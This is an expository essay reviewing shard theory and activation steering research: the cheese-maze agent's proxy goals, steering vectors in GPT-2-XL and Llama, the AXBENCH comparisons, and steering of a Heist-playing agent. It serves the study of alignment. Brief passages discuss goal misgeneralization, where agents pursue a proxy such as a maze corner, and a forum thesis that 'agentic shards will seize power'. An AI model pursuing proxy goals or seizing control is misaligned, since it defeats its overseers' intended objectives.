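Turner also argued that inductive biases, a learning method's tendencies to arrive at some solutions rather than others, do more than break ties between the policies that earn the most reward. People often talk, he wrote, as if that were all they did. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward in training for n = 1, but not for n = 5. If reward came strictly first, Turner argued, the n = 5 mouse would always go to the cheese. Instead it has several goals, and some of them, such as going to the corner, do not maximize reward even in training.

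A commenter asked whether anyone holds the view Turner was attacking, that inductive biases only break ties. If that were true, training would nearly always produce a network that memorised its data, and the commenter had never seen anyone predict this.

Another problem with the argument is that "go up and right, then go to any cheese nearby" earns practically full reward in the n = 5 training mazes, and fails only when the cheese is not near the top right. The policy as a whole can therefore be close to reward-maximizing in training even though one of its parts, taken alone, is not. Turner's example is good evidence against the claim that the mouse learned one simple goal that happened to fit the training data, but much weaker evidence against the idea that training selects for reward.

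*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains a more careful version of the selection view, in which training finds policies that are only approximately optimal. The total reward in each maze is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training is assumed to stop within ε of the best possible average. If the mazes that separate the true goal from a proxy make up a share α of training, and α is no greater than ε, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still be good enough, even if it earns slightly less than the best policy. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, so which policy training finds still depends on inductive biases.

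### Would better training give a pure cheese-finder?

One critic thought the maze network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. The critic predicted that as agents improve, "it wants the cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than any in terms of shards. Turner answered that the network was strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. He offered to bet on the general claim and added that shards describe even GPT-4 better than a single objective does.

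The critic proposed training DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment as well as a policy, on the same mazes and then testing whether it could find the cheese when the cheese could be anywhere. The critic would bet at even odds that it would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, and gave a 20 per cent chance that it would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Turner, who did not know the algorithm well, would be "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second. He also thought the outcome would matter little for shard theory as applied to language models. The exchange ended without anyone running the experiment.

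They also disagreed about the training mazes. The critic expected a slight change to the mazes, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner, to produce a mouse that nearly always finds the cheese. Turner expected many slight changes to fail, and pointed out that even the n = 15 mouse sometimes goes to the corner. But he accepted that scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

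*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that, under standard training, the rebuilt mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of its training mazes had cheese placed anywhere rather than only in the corner. In a separate experiment with rare off-corner mazes, the researchers varied how far from the corner the cheese could be, and standard training did badly at every setting. These results support Turner's point about slight changes. However, 10 per cent is a small share, and the critic's two-corner proposal might well involve more off-corner cheese than that, although always in the same region.

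Changing the training method helped more. The researchers let an adversary choose mazes where the mouse fell far short of the best possible reward, so it kept picking mazes where the mouse ignored the cheese. With this method, 1 per cent of off-corner mazes was enough, although some of the resulting agents still had blind spots. The networks had much the same design as the one Team Shard studied, so this kind of network does not inevitably learn a mixture of goals. The critic was right that better training could largely remove it. The researchers did not test a stronger learner like DreamerV3, so that bet remains unresolved.

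A larger experiment partly supports both sides. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then gave each agent pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. If an agent's preferences are coherent, each object should have a single score, and the probability of choosing A over B should depend only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73 per cent of the time.

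That looks like a utility function, but each preference is an average over 100 mazes, so the scores can't show whether an agent prefers A when A is close and B when B is close, the kind of context-dependence at issue in the cheese maze. Training history also affected the agents' preferences, as shard theory would predict. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second, and when the two targets shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. The effect of order was small overall, though, and a model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well as Brown and Young's own model.

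### Later judgements of the theory

Turner later wrote that he had burned out on explaining shard theory before getting past the introductory material. He added that theoretical progress had seemed less important while he had not confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards. He said he later found evidence in the maze network that they do. One critic complained that shard theory's advocates were so keen to rebut the idea of a rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner replied that he had written about that question.

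The same question is the main topic of *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion prompted by language models that write out their reasoning. One participant thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they are not maximizers and do not treat reward as their target. But they call it "dangerously incomplete" for future systems, because greater intelligence and reflection could by default turn a collection of shards into a maximizer. The person who opened the discussion had similarly argued that a more agentic shard would eventually take control. They then noticed that a well-known summary of shard theory lists "agentic shards will seize power" among its theses, and were unsure whether the theory is supposed to hold after that happens.

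## The steering conjecture after the maze, 2023 to 2026

Shard theory gave Team Shard a reason to expect steering to work outside mazes. Julian Schulz, who gave the team feedback on its next project, explained that a network's weights determine how it behaves in general, while its activations hold information about its present situation. If different situations activate different goals, the activations should also hold information about which goal is active, and editing them could change that goal. Schulz thought it might be harder to direct an agent toward a goal that none of its shards already encodes.

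### A weak and a strong conjecture

Turner's main example of the algebraic value-editing conjecture is a "niceness vector". Someone runs a language model on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice completions, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to later forward passes.

The weak form of the conjecture is only that some vector of this kind changes a language model's behaviour. The strong form is that such vectors change a model's values deeply and reliably, and that people can combine them. Turner was ambivalent about the strong form from the start, writing that even if the weak form held, working "well or deeply or reliably" would be "another question entirely". When a reader later objected to the phrase "algebraic value editing", arguing that nobody even knows what values are, Turner replied that he had already phased it out for that reason.

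The strong form would be very useful if true. Turner imagined a model that is always disposed against being nice, but slightly less so in one situation than in another. Adding the difference between its activations in those two situations, with a large coefficient, might make the model nice. Subtracting a "reasoning about deception" vector might remove deception. If n vectors combine without interfering with one another, and each can be added strongly or weakly, subtracted strongly or weakly, or left out, there are 5^n configurations, or nearly ten million for ten vectors.

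The maze results gave these hopes little support, because the top-right vector worked in only one direction and the one combination Turner tried was an easy case.

Turner later listed three conditions that would be enough for a vector to strongly activate, say, a motivation to be helpful:

- The network's weights already contain circuitry for helpfulness.
- Adding some direction engages that circuitry without much damage to the network's other abilities.
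- Some pair of inputs produces activations that differ mainly along that direction.

He thought the second was probably true if shard theory was right, and that the third then probably was too. The big problem was knowing which pair of inputs to use. The first condition also means that steering can't fully replace training.

### Turner's odds and his readers'

In January 2023, when he had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner thought there was a 60 per cent chance that value editing could quickly remove or modify influences on language models' decisions, such as a tendency to be nice, without finetuning (further training on chosen examples). On 4 March he lowered this to 35 per cent because several other vectors had failed in the maze network. On 9 March he raised it to 65 per cent, citing additional results and related work he had since learned about. His evidence by then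 included the top-right vector.

In the post that introduced the vector, Turner asked readers for their own probabilities before the team published its first language-model results. The team would settle the questions by its own qualitative judgement. Here are the forecasts that three readers left under Turner's post, with what the first experiments found:

| Question | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | First results |
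|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for at least one vector | 85% | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Works better in larger models | 55% | 75% | 55% | Unsettled |
| Edits that work well can be combined | 70% | 80% | 60% | Sometimes, in brief tests |
| Edits are hard to make without substantial damage to capabilities | 50% | 25% | 25% | No, for well-chosen settings |
| "Love" vector | 80% | 70% | 70% | Found |
| "Accepting death" vector | 80% | 20% | 70% | Found |
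| "Speaking French" vector | 85% | 80% | 95% | Not found |
| "Truth-telling" vector | 50% | 10% | 25% | Not found |

All three were right about the weak form. They were also confident about a French vector, but the team failed to find one after trying for about an hour. A reader then found one by a more laborious method, using sentences that begin in English and switch to French partway through. With this vector added, a small model produced French-looking nonsense. The larger model that the team had used quickly switched to French, though Turner suspected that such a large edit was simply overwriting the existing activations.

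Reader A had good reason to doubt the truth-telling vector. One could probably find vectors that make a model less likely to write fiction or describe conspiracy theories, but adding them together would not stop the model from saying false things for other reasons.

### From mazes to prompts

The language model in the first experiments was GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of 1,600 numbers for each token. Each layer reads these lists and adds to them. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call their method Activation Addition. It uses a pair of short prompts where the maze work used a pair of images:

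new activations = original activations + c × (activations on first prompt − activations on second prompt),

where c is the coefficient.

In one example, the team applied the pair "Love" and "Hate" just before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. "Hate" splits into two tokens and "Love" is one, so they padded "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. GPT-2-XL also puts the same marker at the start of every text, and its activations cancel in the subtraction, leaving two lists of 1,600 differences. For the prompt "I hate you because", the team multiplied these differences by 5 and added them to the lists for "I" and "hate". The later layers worked from the altered numbers, which changed the words that followed. The model continued the prompt with an insult when there was no edit, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when there was.

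That example is the best of 30 attempts, and most of the team's other published examples are the best of three. The method is also less justified here than in the maze, where adding the top-right vector when the mouse is on its starting square exactly reproduces a forward pass in a maze with the corridor open. Probably no prompt produces the activations of "I hate you because" plus five times the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, so the model has to process activations that never occurred in training.

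The team tested random vectors, a control that is missing for the top-right vector. Random vectors of the same size as an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector barely changed the text, although across dozens of prompts they disturbed the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did. The anger vector therefore makes the text angry because of its direction, not its size alone.

To check for damage, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. At suitable layers, a "weddings" vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and left it about the same on sentences about shipping. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity about as much on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13 per cent on the shipping sentences, so the vector isn't equivalent to an extra word in the prompt. The team acknowledged that this doesn't show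 that steering beats prompting, since nobody would write a prompt that way. The wedding vector also shared two oddities with the top-right vector. Its effect levelled off as the coefficient grew, and it worked in only one direction.

Turner and colleagues later measured a wider range of effects. When they steered at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2 per cent without steering. The effect on toxicity was more modest. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering cut the average toxicity score of OPT, an older open model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its text somewhat less fluent. For the newer LLaMA-3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering also turned negative film reviews positive better than any other method they compared.

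These results establish the weak form, but they concern topic, tone and sentiment. In the one early attempt at something closer to an instruction, the team tried to make GPT-2-XL write a special phrase after the word "goose", but it produced incoherent text about geese and dying. Turner still thought the method might allow only "superficial stylistic edits".

Researchers soon replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which Turner co-wrote, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the differences in activations between paired examples, such as factual and hallucinated answers, and add the result at every token after the user's prompt. They report that positive and negative coefficients both work, which suggests that the one-way effect in the maze is not a general feature of steering vectors.

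### Who gets the credit

In May 2024 Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a temporary version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified an internal feature for it. Turner returned to the March 2023 maze post to "claim the points", calling himself "extremely prescient" about the importance of activation engineering. He pointed out that he had based his 60 per cent on a few mazes, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors".

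Nishant Subramani and colleagues published steering vectors for a frozen language model in 2022, and the October maze paper cites their work. They used gradient descent, a step-by-step search, to find a vector that made the model produce a chosen sentence, and they also used vectors to change the style of text. Turner and colleagues take the term "steering vector" from that work. They trace the wider idea back to a 2020 method that used a separate classifier to nudge a model's activations toward an attribute, and to image models in which adding a vector produced a smile.

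Team Shard added a simple recipe that replaces the search with two forward passes and a subtraction. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method at nearly the same time. They computed vectors from true and false statements and steered a model toward truthful answers, although their method needed dozens of examples. Turner deserves credit for the forecast, since 60 per cent was a bold number on that evidence. But Golden Gate Claude is weaker support for the conjecture than he implied. Anthropic didn't use the simple recipe to find its feature, but trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The effect, making a chatbot talk about a bridge, was also much like making GPT-2-XL talk about weddings.

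### Steering against prompting and finetuning

The early language-model tests mostly compared steering with doing nothing or with crude alternatives. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared it with good prompts and with finetuning, on 500 concepts and two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept. They then gave the steered model ordinary instructions, and another language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

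3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A model that talks about nothing but bridges and ignores the question therefore gets no credit. The researchers chose the strength of each steering vector on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
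| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains a single steering direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Difference in means is the method most similar to the top-right vector. It averages the activations over examples with the concept, subtracts the average over examples without it, and adds the result to the model's activations. It scores about a quarter as much as prompting, and it does no better in the larger model. Averaged over the two layers tested in each model, its score is 0.24 in both, while the score for prompting rises from 0.71 to 1.07. This is some evidence against the view of readers who expected steering to work better in larger models.

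The difference vector is good at detecting concepts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it ranked a passage with the concept above one without it about 94 per cent of the time, slightly better than asking a language model. But a direction that detects a concept is evidently not always a good one for steering. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding one vector, and it scores more than twice as high because training picks a better direction. The results are therefore stronger evidence against finding vectors by simple subtraction than against steering by adding vectors. However, training doesn't always find a good steering direction, since another trained vector scored only 0.026.

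For every method, larger coefficients made the model worse at following instructions. This is a serious problem for the strong form, which needs large coefficients to turn a faint difference in niceness into a nice model. But the benchmark's concepts come from automatic labels for autoencoder features, and many concern particular words rather than broad traits, so a low score at inserting them into an answer is only indirect evidence about honesty or deception.

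Steering has done better where a model already has an ability but fails to use it. Language models that predict variable types in code can make mistakes after small, misleading changes to the code, such as unhelpful variable names. Adding steering vectors corrects many of these mistakes, apparently by reactivating a mechanism that the misleading code had left inactive. A Bau Lab course page on steering with programming concepts describes the method as about as effective as finetuning. The results fit the first of Turner's conditions, that the circuitry must already be there.

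### Back to game-playing agents

Turner had also estimated the probability that value editing would work on agents that play Atari games, moving from 50 per cent to 30 and then to 80. The closest follow-up to the maze work used the game Heist, in which an agent collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained a smaller variant of the maze network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, to play Heist almost perfectly.

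The student then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, so that it could go straight to any of them. It still took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. A far simpler edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer, controlled this choice much better than steering by activation differences, the method used in the cheese maze. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. The agent still navigated competently.

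The best value to add depends on the layer and is hard to predict. In the second layer, adding just 0.3 made the agent go for red 75 per cent of the time. The gem was the hardest target to steer towards by editing the later layers, but edits to the first layer made the agent go for it half the time.

Such a crude edit may work because the Heist network seems to distinguish objects by how strongly the same channels activate. Team Shard had found channels that track the cheese in the cheese maze, but the Heist network has no separate channels for each key. When the student replaced one object with another at the end of a corridor, the same channels responded in nearly the same pattern over time (the correlations averaged 0.93 to 0.96), but at a different overall level. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze the agent had yet to visit, and they rose toward zero as it collected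 each object. Sparse autoencoders trained on these layers showed the same sharing, so it probably isn't just a result of squeezing many features into a few channels.

The student proposed that adding a positive number makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and green is next. If so, the edit changes the agent's representation of the game's stage, not its preference for green keys. The top-right vector is ambiguous in the same way, since it may work by making a closed corridor look open. The proposal doesn't explain why adding a negative number leads the agent to the red key, though the student suggested some kind of wraparound effect.

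The student tested the marking of unvisited areas more directly in a second experiment. When the student set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth arm every time, whichever objects the zeroed arms contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Zero is well within the network's normal range, so these edits are good evidence about how it ordinarily works. Many of the student's other successful edits, which set one activation in a channel to a chosen value, needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Those edits show that a network can be redirected, but they may work by using its weights in ways that never occur in play. The study also covers only one game and one small network design, and mostly a single saved copy of the network.

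These agents are all small convolutional networks. *Searching for Goals* looks for goals in a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The transformer plays Craftax, a Minecraft-like game, and keeps a record of past observations. The post also discusses an agent that other researchers found plans by searching from both ends of a problem. Redirecting that agent to a new goal wasn't feasible in its environment.
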